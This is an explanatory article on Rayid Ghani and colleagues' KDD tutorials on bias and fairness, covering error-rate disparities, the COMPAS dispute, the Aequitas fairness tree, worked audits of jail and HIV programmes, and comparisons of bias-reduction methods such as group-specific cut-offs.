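# Rayid Ghani's KDD tutorials on bias and fairness in data science systems

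## What the tutorials were and the measures they teach

In 2020 and 2023, the computer scientist Rayid Ghani and his colleagues taught a tutorial on bias and fairness at KDD, one of the main academic conferences on data mining. It was for data scientists whose models help an organisation decide, for example, which patients get a call from a nurse, which landlords get an inspection, or which defendants stay in jail before trial. The tutors call these actions interventions. Any model that picks people for an intervention will pick some wrongly and overlook others, and these errors may fall more heavily on one race, sex or age group than on another. The tutorials teach ways to measure that difference and a way to decide which measure matters for a given intervention.

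Ghani is a professor of machine learning and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University. He previously directed the Center for Data Science and Public Policy at the University of Chicago, which built predictive models for governments and non-profit organisations. His co-tutors in 2020, Kit Rodolfa and Pedro Saleiro, worked with him there. In 2018 the Chicago group released Aequitas, the open-source audit toolkit that the tutorials use. Saleiro then moved to Feedzai, a company that detects payment fraud, to lead a research group on fairness. By 2023 Rodolfa was at Stanford's RegLab.

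### The sessions, 2019 to 2023

Saleiro taught an early version alone in 2019 at PyCon DE, a German conference on the Python programming language. PyCon DE's *Fairness in decision-making with AI* is a machine-made transcript of that session. He told the audience that he had planned more coding, but had learned from earlier talks that people found the toolkit easy to run and its results hard to reason about. So he spent most of the time on how to interpret those results.

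He opened with a project in Johnson County, Kansas. The Chicago team had linked the county's records on ambulance calls, police contacts, jail bookings and mental health care. They used these records to predict which people with signs of mental illness and a jail booking in the past three years would be booked again within the next year. Mental health workers then contacted the people at the top of the list. Saleiro pointed out that only the mental health service received the predictions because police could have used the same list to arrest people. A wrong prediction from the same model would lead mental health workers to offer unneeded help, but could lead police to make an unjust arrest.

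The 2020 KDD tutorial, *Dealing with Bias and Fairness in Data Science Systems*, kept much of the plan of a 2019 PyCon session, *Fairness in decision-making with AI*. The PyCon listing described a session that moved from metrics and definitions to case studies and audits with Aequitas, and the KDD abstract has nearly the same wording. In the abstract, the tutors complained that research had concentrated on theory and on a narrow set of applications and data sets, and that people who build real decision systems lacked practical training materials, methodologies and tools.

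That complaint applies only partly to KDD's earlier fairness tutorials. The 2016 tutorial, *Algorithmic bias from discrimination discovery to fairness aware data mining*, surveyed algorithms for detecting and preventing discrimination, so it fits the description well enough. The 2019 tutorial, whose website is titled *kdd19 fairness tutorial*, fits less well because its presenters, who worked at Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn, covered industry practice and lessons from their own products. Judging by these descriptions, Ghani's group mainly added experience from public policy and an insistence on starting from the intervention.

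KDD met online in 2020. Saleiro (2020) repeated the tutorial under the same title that September, in a 55-minute video session. That year the three tutors also published "Bias and Fairness", a new chapter in the second edition of *Big Data and Social Science*, the Coleridge Initiative's textbook for social scientists and government staff.

Ghani, Rodolfa and colleagues (2023) taught the revised version, *Addressing Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning*, in Long Beach, California, with Sérgio Jesus as a fourth tutor. The 2023 abstract adds references that were not in the 2020 one, including work on training models under fairness constraints and criticism of using COMPAS, a popular data set on American defendants, as a benchmark. Later that year, Ghani and Rodolfa taught part of the material with Lingwei Cheng of Carnegie Mellon in an afternoon workshop at APPAM, a public policy conference.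 In *Fairness Tree Workshop*, Cheng, Ghani and Rodolfa (2023) objected that teams usually either pick a fairness metric arbitrarily or compute every metric they can. Participants took the roles of people affected by three systems, for child welfare investigations, rental assistance and tax audits, and worked out what each person would want from the model.

The KDD proceedings contain the tutorials' abstracts, which were two pages long in 2023, but not the slides or notebooks. They do not show how the tutors divided their time or which exercises they set. The tutors explain the measures in more detail in Saleiro's 2019 transcript, the APPAM workshop slides, and the paper that introduced Aequitas.

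### Selecting the top k

The models give each person a score between 0 and 1 for the risk of some outcome, such as a return to jail. The organisation ranks people by score and acts on the k highest, where k is the number its budget allows. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) describes a project in which a large US city could offer help to 150 of about 400,000 people who had repeated contact with the criminal justice system. Only 4.4% of people picked at random would have returned to jail within six months. A model that predicted "no return" for everyone would therefore have been right about more than 95% of them, but useless for choosing whom to help. So the group judges models by precision at the top k, the share of the k selected people whose outcome is positive. An outcome is "positive" if the predicted event happens, even when that event is unwelcome.

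Some decisions are made one at a time, as with card payments, so there is no list to rank and the organisation sets a cut-off score in advance. The error measures work the same way as they do for a ranked list.

Saleiro explained the measures at PyCon DE with 20 invented people, six of whom have a positive outcome. The base rate, the share of a group whose true outcome is positive, is therefore 30%. His model ranks four of the six at the top. If it selects the top four people (k = 4), it makes no wrong selections but misses two people whose outcome is positive. If it selects the top ten (k = 10), it finds all six but also selects four people whose outcome is negative.

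| Measure | What it counts | k = 4 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (FPR) | Among people whose true outcome is negative, the share selected | 0/14 = 0 | 4/14 = 0.29 |
| False negative rate (FNR) | Among people whose true outcome is positive, the share missed | 2/6 = 0.33 | 0/6 = 0 |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | Among people selected, the share whose true outcome is negative | 0/4 = 0 | 4/10 = 0.40 |
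| False omission rate (FOR) | Among people not selected, the share whose true outcome is positive | 2/16 = 0.125 | 0/10 = 0 |

Recall, the share of actual positives that the model catches, is 1 minus the FNR, and precision is 1 minus the FDR.

Both columns use the same model and scores; only the budget differs. Even a perfect ranking would miss two of the six people at k = 4, because there are only four places. Saleiro used this example to warn about the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a popular summary of a model's quality over all possible cut-offs. An organisation works at one cut-off, where two models with the same AUC may behave quite differently.

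### Equal precision, equal recall, unequal false positive rates

Saleiro next divided the 20 people by skin colour and kept k at 10. The model selects five people from each group and is wrong about two of each five.

| | White | Non-white |
|---|---|---|
| People | 11 | 9 |
| True outcome positive | 3 | 3 |
| Base rate | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| False positives | 2 | 2 |
| Recall | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Precision | 0.6 | 0.6 |
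| FPR | 2/8 = 0.25 | 2/6 = 0.33 |

The model has the same recall and precision for white and non-white people. But among people whose true outcome is negative, it wrongly selects one in three non-white people and one in four white people.

A short calculation explains the gap. The ratio of wrong to right selections in a group is FDR/(1 − FDR), so the number of false positives is the number of true positives multiplied by that ratio. The number of true positives is recall multiplied by the number of people whose outcome is positive. To get the FPR, divide the false positives by the number of people whose outcome is negative. If p is the base rate, there are p/(1 − p) positive people for every negative one, and therefore

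FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × recall.

For the white group this gives 3/8 × 0.4/0.6 × 1 = 0.25, and for the non-white group 3/6 × 0.4/0.6 × 1 = 0.33. The last two factors are the same for both groups, so the whole gap comes from the base rates.

Suppose someone wanted to lower the non-white group's FPR to 0.25. If recall stayed at 1.0, precision for that group would have to rise from 0.6 to 0.67. If precision stayed at 0.6, recall would have to fall to 0.75, and the model would miss a quarter of the non-white people it should find. Either change would make the groups differ on a measure that had been equal.

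The tutors express such a gap as a disparity, which is one group's value divided by a reference group's. Here the FPR disparity is 0.33/0.25, or 1.33. Disparities between 0.8 and 1.25 count as parity under a convention that machine learning researchers borrowed from American discrimination cases. This model therefore passes on precision and recall but fails on FPR. Saleiro called the 80% boundary arbitrary. The example is also far too small to support a finding about any real model. With one fewer false positive, the non-white group's FPR would be 0.17, below the white group's 0.25.

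Later in the session he turned to bail, where a false positive is a person whom a court wrongly keeps in jail. People who want these errors spread fairly might ask for the same number in each group, or the same number relative to group size. They might instead ask for the same share of errors among those denied bail (the FDR) or among those who should have gone free (the FPR). If the 20 invented people were defendants, the model's four errors would be split evenly, with two in each group, and the FDR would be 0.4 for both. The groups would still differ in errors relative to group size (0.18 and 0.22) and in FPR.

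### The COMPAS dispute

The tutors' real-world example of this conflict is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending and that judges in Broward County, Florida, have used. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation that called it biased against Black people. Ghani, Rodolfa and Cheng (2023) restate the findings as error rates in their APPAM slides, *Determining Fairness Goals when Designing AI Systems*. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk twice as often as white defendants, a disparity in FPR. Among people who did reoffend, it wrongly labelled white defendants low-risk nearly twice as often as Black defendants, a disparity in FNR.

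*How to evaluate automated decision systems* recounts that Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, rejected the charge in a technical report. Northpointe argued that COMPAS had similar precision across racial groups, meaning that about the same share of the people it rated high-risk reoffended in each group. The workshop slides present the two positions side by side and include questions for participants about which party is right and whether an algorithm could satisfy both.

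*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) had shown that no tool can meet all of the usual fairness criteria at once when base rates differ between groups. The slides lead participants to this result through the formula above. If base rates differ and the FDR is equal, the groups may have equal FPR or equal FNR, but not both. The only exceptions are a model that never selects anyone wrongly and one that never selects anyone rightly. Saleiro's model at k = 4 is the first kind of exception, since it has no false positives and its FPR is therefore zero in every group.

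In the COMPAS data, the base rates are about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, according to the course notes *Bias and Fairness in Automated Decision Systems*. By the formula, a tool with equal precision and recall for both groups would still have an FPR about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. ProPublica found a ratio of about two, so different base rates account for much of the disparity but not all of it. The FNR helps to explain the rest. COMPAS caught a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended, and higher recall raises the FPR when precision stays the same.

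This does not show that the tool is fair, because the base rates come from arrest data, as the course notes caution. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects policing. Saleiro regarded labels, the recorded outcomes that a model learns from, as the most troublesome source of bias in the data. He told the PyCon DE audience that an audit with Aequitas assumes that errors in the labels are random. None of the four error rates can reveal bias in the record of who reoffended.

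Chouldechova's result rules out only exact equality, whereas the tutors count a range of disparities as parity. For example, at the COMPAS base rates, a hypothetical tool could have an FDR of 0.36 and a recall of 0.63 for Black defendants, and an FDR of 0.40 and a recall of 0.70 for white defendants. The FPRs would then be about 0.37 and 0.30, and the disparities in FPR, FNR and FDR would all lie between 0.8 and 1.25. These values are arithmetically possible, but whether a real model could reach them depends on how well it predicts. The further apart the base rates are, the harder it is to keep all three disparities within that range.

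COMPAS has become a standard teaching case well beyond these tutorials. Rodà, in *The COMPAS case*, recommends it for showing students the limits of each way of analysing fairness, and Stanford MS&E 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* uses it to introduce the point that choosing a definition of fairness is a choice about values. It serves that purpose well, but it is a weaker guide to what an auditor will meet elsewhere. The tutors complained in 2020 about research that used only a few data sets. Saleiro mentioned, for instance, that the ethnicity column in his American projects could have 13 or 15 categories, while the textbook examples compare two.

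Saleiro asked his audience whether the gap between 0.25 and 0.33 was a problem, and answered that it depends on the intervention. An unneeded nutrition consultation does very little harm to the person who gets it and mainly wastes money, but a false positive that sends someone to jail harms that person directly. He thought that the organisation carrying out the intervention should decide which errors matter most, and that the data scientist should give it a clear set of options. To help with that decision, the Chicago group had drawn up the fairness tree, a flowchart of questions about the intervention.

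## How the fairness tree leads to a measure

Before the Chicago group released Aequitas in 2018, it asked data scientists and policymakers to use the toolkit on real projects. Saleiro and colleagues report that both complained that there were too many measures and no guidance on which fitted their problem. The group therefore designed the fairness tree with policymakers. A user who answers that the intervention helps people has in effect chosen to look at false negatives, without needing to know the term.

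### From the first question to the last

Saleiro took his PyCon DE audience through the tree from the top. The first question is whether the user cares about who gets selected or about who suffers from the model's errors. A university might care mainly about the mix of students it admits, while a court might care mainly about jailing the wrong people.

A user who cares about selection then chooses between equal numbers from each group and numbers in proportion to the population. If 60% of a city's residents belong to group A and 40% to group B, proportional selection would give group A 60% of the interventions. Proportional selection also requires choosing which population to use. For a benefit programme, the tutors' chapter in the Coleridge Initiative textbook lists past applicants, everyone who might apply if they knew about the programme, and the public at large. Each choice could lead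 to a different conclusion about the same model. The names can also mislead, because Saleiro called proportional selection "demographic parity", but in 2018 he and his co-authors had used that term for equal numbers.

Neither selection measure uses the true outcomes. Saleiro called it a common misconception that proportional selection guarantees fair results. To fill its quotas, an organisation may have to move people whose outcome is negative up the list, where they take places from people who need help.

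A user who cares about errors next decides whether the labels are trustworthy. If they are not, the path ends at counterfactual fairness, a family of methods for working out whether a prediction would have differed had the person belonged to another group. If they are, the next question is whether the intervention is punitive or assistive. Jailing a defendant before trial is punitive and harms the person selected, so the errors to compare are false positives. A food subsidy is assistive, and the harm falls on families that the programme misses, so the errors to compare are false negatives.

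The last question is which people the errors should be equally common among. The table combines Saleiro's 2019 account with the tree's end points in the textbook and in *Case Study* (2020), a paper by Rodolfa, Ghani and others about a project in Los Angeles.

| What the user cares about | People to compare across groups | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Selection, equal numbers | People the model selects | Number selected from each group |
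| Selection, in proportion | Everyone in the group | Share of the group selected |
| Errors, labels not trusted | – | Counterfactual fairness |
| Errors, punitive intervention | Everyone in the group | False positives divided by group size |
| Errors, punitive intervention | People the model selects | FDR |
| Errors, punitive intervention | People whose true outcome is negative | FPR |
| Errors, assistive intervention | Everyone in the group | False negatives divided by group size |
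| Errors, assistive intervention | People the model does not select | FOR |
| Errors, assistive intervention | People whose true outcome is positive | FNR |
| Errors, assistive intervention that reaches only a small fraction of those in need | People whose true outcome is positive | Recall |

Two invented examples in the textbook chapter show how much depends on that last question. In the first, group A has 10,000 members and group B has 30,000. A court jails 100 people from each group, including 10 innocent people from group A and 30 from group B. The court has therefore wrongly jailed 0.1% of each group, but 10% of the prisoners from group A are innocent, compared with 30% of those from group B. The tutors point out that inmates could notice this difference themselves.

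In the second example, both of those measures are the same for the two groups. The court has wrongly jailed 1% of each group, and 10% of each group's prisoners are innocent. But group A has only ten innocent members and the court has jailed all of them, so its FPR is 100%. Group B has 2,730 innocent members, of whom 30 are in jail, so its FPR is 1.1%. The tutors admit that they exaggerated the numbers to make the point.

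### When a programme can help only a few

The row for small assistive programmes reflects a change since 2018, when Saleiro and colleagues named two measures for assistive interventions, FOR and FNR. For the city that could help 150 of about 400,000 people, they ruled out FNR and chose FOR. Two years later, *Case Study* revisited that project, concluded that FOR was not meaningful for such a small programme, and chose recall instead.

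By their figures, 150 selections could barely change the false omission rate (FOR). The list for January 2017 held 415,614 people, of whom 18,374 had a new case or jail booking in the next six months. The model's 150 selections included 109 of these. That left 18,265 people in need among the 415,464 not selected, an FOR of 4.40%, compared with a base rate of 4.42%. Even 150 correct selections would have lowered the FOR only to 4.39%.

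A group's FOR in such a programme is therefore almost the same as its base rate, whichever people the model selects. The 2018 audit found an FOR of 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for white people, a disparity of 1.6. The two groups' base rates in *Case Study* have about the same ratio. So the audit mostly measured a difference in how often people came back into the criminal justice system, and no choice of 150 people could have removed it.

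FNR fails in a different way, because it is close to 100% for every group. The model's recall was 0.66% for white people and 0.81% for the group with the highest recall, so their FNRs were 99.34% and 99.19%. The ratio of those FNRs is almost exactly 1, well within the usual test of 0.8 to 1.25. A group from which the model selected nobody would also pass, with an FNR of 100%, even though its recall would be zero. Exactly equal recall means exactly equal FNR, but when an auditor allows a range of ratios, only recall is useful here.

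The textbook chapter also presents recall as a way for a programme that cannot serve everyone to at least serve each group according to its need. An organisation that wants to narrow an existing gap may go further and set each group's recall in proportion to its base rate, so a group with twice the base rate gets twice the recall. The tutors call this a rule of thumb, and it assumes the intervention works equally well for every group.

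### Diabetes screening

At the 2023 APPAM workshop, Ghani and colleagues used diabetes screening to explain how one intervention can look different to different people. They filled in a table with four cells, one for each combination of need and action.

| | The clinic screens the patient | The clinic does not screen the patient |
|---|---|---|
| The patient needs screening | Helps the patient | Harms the patient |
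| The patient does not need screening | Roughly neutral for the patient; wastes the programme administrator's money | Neutral for the patient; good for the administrator |

For patients, the only harmful cell is the one where the clinic misses someone who needs screening. They would rather have too much screening than too little, so their answers lead to FNR. The administrator in the example thinks spending money on people who do not need screening is much worse than missing someone who may need it, so the administrator's answers lead to FPR.

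The administrator's half of the example is less convincing. Waste depends on how many unneeded screenings the clinic carries out, while parity in FPR depends on how evenly they fall across groups. A clinic that needlessly screened 40% of the healthy people in every group would satisfy parity and still waste a great deal of money. *Case Study* had kept the two apart, counting false positives in Los Angeles as wasted effort but seeing few questions of equity in them. Precision, which the group already uses to judge its models, seems to fit the administrator's worry better.

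In a separate talk, *Using Data Science to Achieve Fair and Equitable Outcomes*, Ghani presented a real diabetes-screening project that compared groups by FOR instead. The test data covered 205,485 patients who saw a doctor in 2014, about 3.4% of whom were diagnosed with diabetes within three years. The choice between FNR and FOR depends on the tree's last question, which is whether to compare patients who will develop diabetes or patients the clinic does not screen. The textbook chapter gives a practical reason to prefer FOR: need is often easier to measure among people who did not get the intervention. But if the clinic could screen only a few hundred of these patients, FOR would be close to the base rate, as in Los Angeles.

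### Child welfare

Saleiro generally advised his PyCon DE audience to follow one branch and ignore the measures on the other, which he thought would only distract them. His main exception was child welfare, where he had audited models that helped social workers decide which homes to inspect for signs of abuse. An inspection is punitive for a good parent, who is harmed by a false positive, but assistive for an abused child, who is harmed by a false negative. He concluded that an auditor should look at both branches. He said the same of medical treatments with side effects and of card payments, where a bank may block an honest customer or let a thief through.

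A model can in principle satisfy both branches, with equal FPR for families and equal FNR for children across racial groups, although its precision must then differ between groups if the base rates do. The harder conflict is that when the agency inspects more homes, it misses fewer children but troubles more innocent families. Each error rate can stay equal across groups as this happens, so the agency cannot use parity to decide how many needless inspections are worth one child found.

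In work accepted for publication in May 2026, Rittenhouse and co-authors studied the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child protection workers in Allegheny County decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. They found that the tool reduced disparities between Black and white children in investigations and in removals from home. Their analysis of false positive and false negative rates suggested that it did so while improving welfare in both groups, a conclusion that an audit of only one branch of the fairness tree could not have supported.

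### The workshop exercises and Cheng's pilot

Participants at the APPAM workshop did three 40-minute group exercises. In the first, they listed the stakeholders in their case, such as the allocation of rental assistance. They discussed what each stakeholder would want the system to achieve, and how each would see a system that prioritized efficiency or one that prioritized fairness. In the second, they filled in the four-cell table and marked each cell as assistive or punitive. In the third, they worked through the fairness tree and recorded which measures each role would prioritize.

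The order matters because the second exercise reveals disagreements that a quick answer to "punitive or assistive?" would hide. In the tax audit case, an honest taxpayer would probably call an audit punitive, while someone who depends on public services might worry more about the fraud that auditors miss. Cheng and colleagues expected participants to arrive at different measures and planned to use the tree to trace each difference to the priorities behind it.

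Cheng's *What is the Fairness Tree?* offers a pilot version that people can click through on their own, with explanations and examples at each branch. It is for developers, policy staff and members of the communities that a system will affect. Users answer from their own point of view. If they cannot answer a question, they are asked to send feedback explaining why, follow one branch to the end, then go back and follow the other. They then rank the two resulting definitions of fairness. This is a sensible approach when a question seems too abstract, since choosing between two concrete measures may be easier. In *Fairness Tree*, a short project summary, Cheng describes using the checklist in conversations to find where policymakers and community members understand fairness differently.

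### Labels, values and who decides

The tree is least helpful to people who distrust their labels. Saleiro advised them to try counterfactual fairness and "see if you get interesting results". He suggested looking for people whose records are identical but whose labels differ, or leaving out one attribute, such as age, and checking whether it alone separates the labels. These checks might find suspicious cases, but they do not produce a disparity that an organisation could track. The textbook chapter recommends counterfactual methods where the causal relationships are well known, and refers readers elsewhere for details.

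More practically, the chapter suggests that dividing false positives by group size may make more sense than using FPR if nobody can say how many people in each group are truly innocent. That removes one doubtful number, but the count of false positives still depends on the same labels. In Los Angeles, the authors did not take the counterfactual approach either. They acknowledged that arrest records may be biased but still used recall, which relies on them. To compensate, they gave the city the option of setting recall in proportion to each group's base rate. Errors in the data do less harm this way in an assistive programme, because the worst result of inflated arrest figures is extra help for the group that police arrest too often. In a punitive programme, the same figures would hide wrongful selections by counting them as correct.

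The bail example shows how a single answer can hide a conflict even when the labels are sound. Saleiro treated bail as purely punitive and told his audience that release does not hurt defendants. A year later the tutors wrote in the textbook chapter that society is also harmed when a released defendant commits a crime. A user who answers "punitive" would never compare errors of this kind across groups. In theory, an analyst could estimate the harm from every error and disparity and add them up, but the tutors think that reasonable estimates are not possible in most cases.

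*Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) raises a deeper problem with a comparable decision tree by Ruf and Detyniecki. When users decide which kind of error matters most for fairness, they rely on their own substantive views about what fairness is, which the tree does not supply. They also need an independent basis for judging whether the tree is correct and whether they have applied it properly. The criticism also applies to the Aequitas tree, especially its last question. In the textbook's second jail example, a user who compares prisoners finds perfect equality, while one who compares innocent people finds a disparity of nearly 100 to 1. Knowing that jail is punitive does not help users choose between the two comparisons.

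Nearly every path through the tree ends in some form of parity, and Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, object to parity as a goal. They argue that strictly enforcing popular fairness constraints can worsen outcomes for marginalised groups and even leave every group worse off. Their example is also diabetes screening. A model that ignores race estimates some Asian patients' risk at 1.15% when close to 2% of such patients have diabetes, so it recommends against a screening that would benefit them. It also recommends screening a white patient whose real risk is only 1.3%. If a clinic instead estimated each risk accurately and screened everyone likely to benefit, groups with different levels of risk would generally have different error rates. To equalise those rates, the clinic would have to refuse some useful screenings or carry out some useless ones.

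This argument is strongest where the clinic can screen everyone who would benefit. The Los Angeles programme, by contrast, had 150 places for more than 18,000 people who would come back into the system. Whether to give those places to the 150 people at highest risk or to aim for equal recall is a matter of policy.

The tutors' view of who should make that choice has broadened over time. Saleiro and colleagues designed the 2018 tree from the perspective of a decision-maker who had already settled the main policy options. In the textbook chapter, the tutors call for a detailed discussion among data scientists, decision-makers and the people the model will affect, but leave the final judgement to policymakers. The workshop and Cheng's pilot put more weight on the people affected. None of these versions includes a rule for cases where a patient and an administrator cannot agree on a measure.

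Ghani and colleagues answered this kind of criticism in the workshop. Their slides describe the tree as a starting point for a conversation between machine learning experts, policymakers and those affected, not as "the answer". That is a fair reply to people who want the tree to settle questions of value, but it is less useful to a team that distrusts its labels, because the tree gives that team no measure to start from. They also accept in the textbook chapter that people will find it hard to agree on a definition of fairness in the abstract. They recommend showing everyone preliminary results from several models, so that people can see what they would give up under each definition.

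## The audit workflow, from predictions to a choice of model

Once an organisation has chosen a measure, an audit compares the measure's value across groups and shows whether the differences are within an acceptable range. Saleiro and colleagues designed Aequitas for data scientists comparing models and for policymakers deciding whether to accept one. They recommend that policymakers repeat the audit periodically after the model goes into use. In the PyCon DE session, Saleiro gave the same advice to clients who buy a model from a consultancy.

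### What the auditor supplies

Before using the software, the organisation has to decide what it will do for or to the people selected, how many it has the resources to select, and which groups to compare. It also has to believe that the intervention works as intended. In Los Angeles, the team assumed that social service plans would benefit the people who received them. *Case Study* says that if this proved wrong, the fairness analysis would need to be reviewed, because the analysis treats being missed as the harm.

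The auditor then gives Aequitas a table with one row per person. Each row contains the model's score or decision, the true outcome, and the attributes to compare, such as race or sex. If the table holds scores, the auditor also sets k or a cut-off. An auditor who cares only about who gets selected can leave out the outcomes.

An audit can include attributes that the model did not use. Saleiro warned that removing race from a model does not remove the influence of race, because other features, such as a person's age at first jail booking, may be closely correlated with it. Aequitas automatically splits numerical attributes such as age into bands, but he advised users to choose bands that make sense for their application.

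From this table, Aequitas counts the right and wrong decisions in each group and calculates the error rates. It then compares each group with a reference group and marks the disparity as fair or unfair. People who do not program can upload a file to a web page. Data scientists can use a Python library, or a command-line version that can audit a thousand models in one run.

### The reference group and the 80% rule

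The auditor sets the acceptable range with a number τ between 0 and 1. A group passes if

τ ≤ disparity ≤ 1/τ.

Setting τ to 0.8 gives the usual range of 0.8 to 1.25, known as the "80% rule". With two groups, either can be the reference, because swapping them turns a disparity of 1.2 into 0.83 and both values pass. With three or more groups, the choice of reference group can change the result.

Users can set the reference group to be a historically favoured group, the largest group, or the group with the lowest value on the measure. The last option makes every disparity at least 1, which is easy to read. However, the reference may then change from one measure to the next, and if a small group happens to have no errors, the calculation divides by zero.

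The 2018 jail audit shows how much the choice of reference group matters. The false omission rate (FOR) was 3.5% for white people, 4.4% for Hispanic people and 5.6% for African Americans. With white people as the reference, the disparities are 1.26 for Hispanic people and 1.6 for African Americans, and both fail. With Hispanic people as the reference, the disparities are 0.795 for white people and 1.27 for African Americans, and both narrowly fail. If the three rates had been 3.6%, 4.4% and 5.4%, the model would have failed with white people as the reference but passed with Hispanic people as the reference.

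Saleiro says the 80% boundary comes from American cases in which juries found discrimination when a group received a benefit at less than 80% of the majority's rate. Aequitas applies the same boundary to errors, where the result can depend on whether the auditor counts successes or failures. For example, if a model's precision is 90% for one group and 80% for another, the ratio is 0.89, which passes. But the corresponding false discovery rates are 10% and 20%, and their ratio of 2 fails.

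The range also doesn't account for sample size. White people held about 15 of the 150 places in the jail audit, so one more correct selection would have raised their recall by at least 7%. Aequitas can run significance tests alongside the ratios, and an auditor with groups this small would need them.

### The jail audit

The city could help 150 of about 400,000 people. The Chicago group built several hundred models for it and selected one with a precision of 73%. The city's own method, which ranked people by how often they had recently come into contact with the criminal justice system, had a precision of 43%. Among 150 people, the model therefore found about 110 who would return to the system, and the city's method found about 65.

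The audit also found a false omission rate (FOR) of 6% for people aged 18 to 25 and 3% for those aged 36 to 55. The results for men and women were within the accepted range. Saleiro and colleagues then audited the city's method and concluded that it was more biased than the model on both FOR and false discovery rate.

The FOR part of that conclusion means little, because 150 selections can hardly change the FOR. With a base rate of 4.4%, the FOR is 4.37% for the model and 4.39% for the city's method.

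The disparity between groups is almost as fixed. The shares of each group that the model selected imply that the data covered about 54,000 white people and 90,000 African Americans. Even if the city had been right every time, the disparity would have been 1.56 if all 150 places had gone to African Americans and 1.74 if they had all gone to white people. Every possible list fails the 80% test, and none can be much fairer than another. The model's advantage was that it found about 45 more people who would return.

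### The HIV audit

FOR is more useful in the 2018 paper's audit for an HIV clinic that wanted to predict which of its roughly 1,600 patients would drop out of care. The clinic could help 10% of its patients, and about 10% of appointments had no follow-up, so a perfect list could have brought the FOR close to zero. The group compared its model with rules meant to imitate a clinician's judgement.

| Patients | FOR, expert rules | FOR, model |
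|---|---|---|
| Men | 10.0% | 8.9% |
| Women | 6.4% | 5.7% |
| White | 10.7% | 8.6% |
| African American | 7.7% | 7.2% |

The model has a lower FOR than the rules in every row, but the disparity between the sexes is unchanged. Men's FOR is 1.56 times women's under both, because the rate fell by the same proportion for each sex. Saleiro and colleagues describe the model as less biased than the rules for both sexes, which is wrong by their own definition of disparity. The model does reduce the racial disparity. The ratio of white patients' FOR to African American patients' FOR fell from 1.39 to 1.19, which brings it within the accepted range.

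### Choosing a fairer model from the list

Data scientists usually train many models and keep the most accurate one. Saleiro suggested plotting each model's accuracy against its disparity, since a slightly less accurate model might be much fairer. In *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021), Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani tested this idea and several alternatives on four problems. Three came from the group's work with government agencies, and the fourth used public data from DonorsChoose, a website where teachers raise money for classroom projects.

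| Predicted outcome | Places (k) | Base rate | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to jail, Johnson County | 500 | 12% | Race |
| Housing violation, San Jose | 500 | 43% | Neighbourhood income |
| School dropout, El Salvador | 10,000 | 25% | Pupils old for their grade and others |
| Project not funded, DonorsChoose | 1,000 | 24% | School poverty |

The researchers treated all four interventions as assistive, with a limited number of places, so they measured disparities in recall. They trained models on earlier data and tested them on later data, as an organisation would have to do in practice.

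Picking a fairer model from the list worked badly. For DonorsChoose, removing the disparity meant giving up nearly half the precision. In Johnson County, the disparity still averaged 1.27 after a large loss of precision, and in San Jose the approach did not reduce the disparity. It works only if one of the models happens to be both fair and accurate already, so a different set of models might give better results.

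Methods that change the training data were no more dependable. Leaving out the protected attribute reduced the disparity in two problems, made no difference in San Jose and worsened it somewhat in Johnson County. Lamba and colleagues also tried six ways of rebalancing the training data, but none produced fair results in either place.

They had little success with a training method that penalises unequal false negative rates. It reduced the disparity slightly in three problems and increased it in El Salvador. The method equalises errors around the model's default cut-off, but an organisation with 500 places uses a much higher one, where the errors may be unequal again. The tutors had run into a related difficulty in the 2020 KDD tutorial, when they tried Microsoft's Fairlearn toolkit on the DonorsChoose problem. Fairlearn gave yes-or-no predictions without scores, so they had no good way to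 pick the top 1,000.

### Setting a separate cut-off for each group

The method that worked in all four problems changes how many people are selected from each group without changing the model. *Case Study* describes the procedure, in which the analyst sorts each group by score and works down each list, recording the share of that group's positives found so far. The analyst then merges the lists in order of this running recall and takes the first k people, which gives every group about the same recall. The number of people taken from each group becomes its quota for the next period, when the true outcomes are still unknown.

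This works because recall can only rise as the list gets longer. The false discovery rate can go up or down, so the same procedure would not reliably equalise it.

In Los Angeles, the unadjusted list included too few Hispanic people relative to the number who would return. Equalising recall lowered precision from 72.7% to 70.7%, or from 109 correct selections to 106. Setting recall in proportion to each group's base rate lowered precision by the same amount. The city could instead have kept the original 150 people and added others from the under-represented groups, but this would have required 218 places for equal recall or 228 for proportional recall.

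In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied how reducing disparities affected precision in the same four problems. Before adjustment, recall in Johnson County was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and the disparity in El Salvador reached 250%. Separate cut-offs greatly reduced the disparities, and precision changed by less than one percentage point in every problem. None of the changes was statistically significant (p-values from 0.47 to 0.84). With only five to ten test periods per problem, these results do not rule out a small loss of precision, but a loss of one percentage point on a 500-person list would mean only five fewer correct selections.

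In Johnson County, the researchers also tested different numbers of places and found almost no loss of precision at any of them. Results for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the data, varied more from one period to the next.

A plausible reason for the small loss in accuracy is that, when places are scarce, the people just above and just below the cut-off are all at high risk, so swapping some of them changes the number of correct selections very little. The evidence is encouraging, but it comes from the tutors' own group, and both comparisons cover the same four problems. It also covers only the lists that models produce. Caseworkers may not follow those lists, and an intervention may work better for some groups than for others.

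### When equal recall is expensive

Rodolfa and colleagues expected equal recall to cause larger losses where places are less scarce or where the model predicts much better for one group than for another. In *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) prove that when the number of places is fixed, a difference in predictability between groups can make the loss from equal recall arbitrarily large.

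Suppose, for example, that two groups each have 10,000 members, of whom 1,000 need help, and that there are 1,000 places. The model identifies the people in need perfectly in group A but does no better than chance in group B. If all the places go to group A, the programme reaches 1,000 people in need. In group B, only one selection in ten is correct, so equal recall requires ten times as many places there. Group A then gets 91 places and group B gets 909, and the programme reaches about 182 people in need. If only 100 people in each group needed help and there were 100 places, equal recall would reduce the number reached from 100 to about two.

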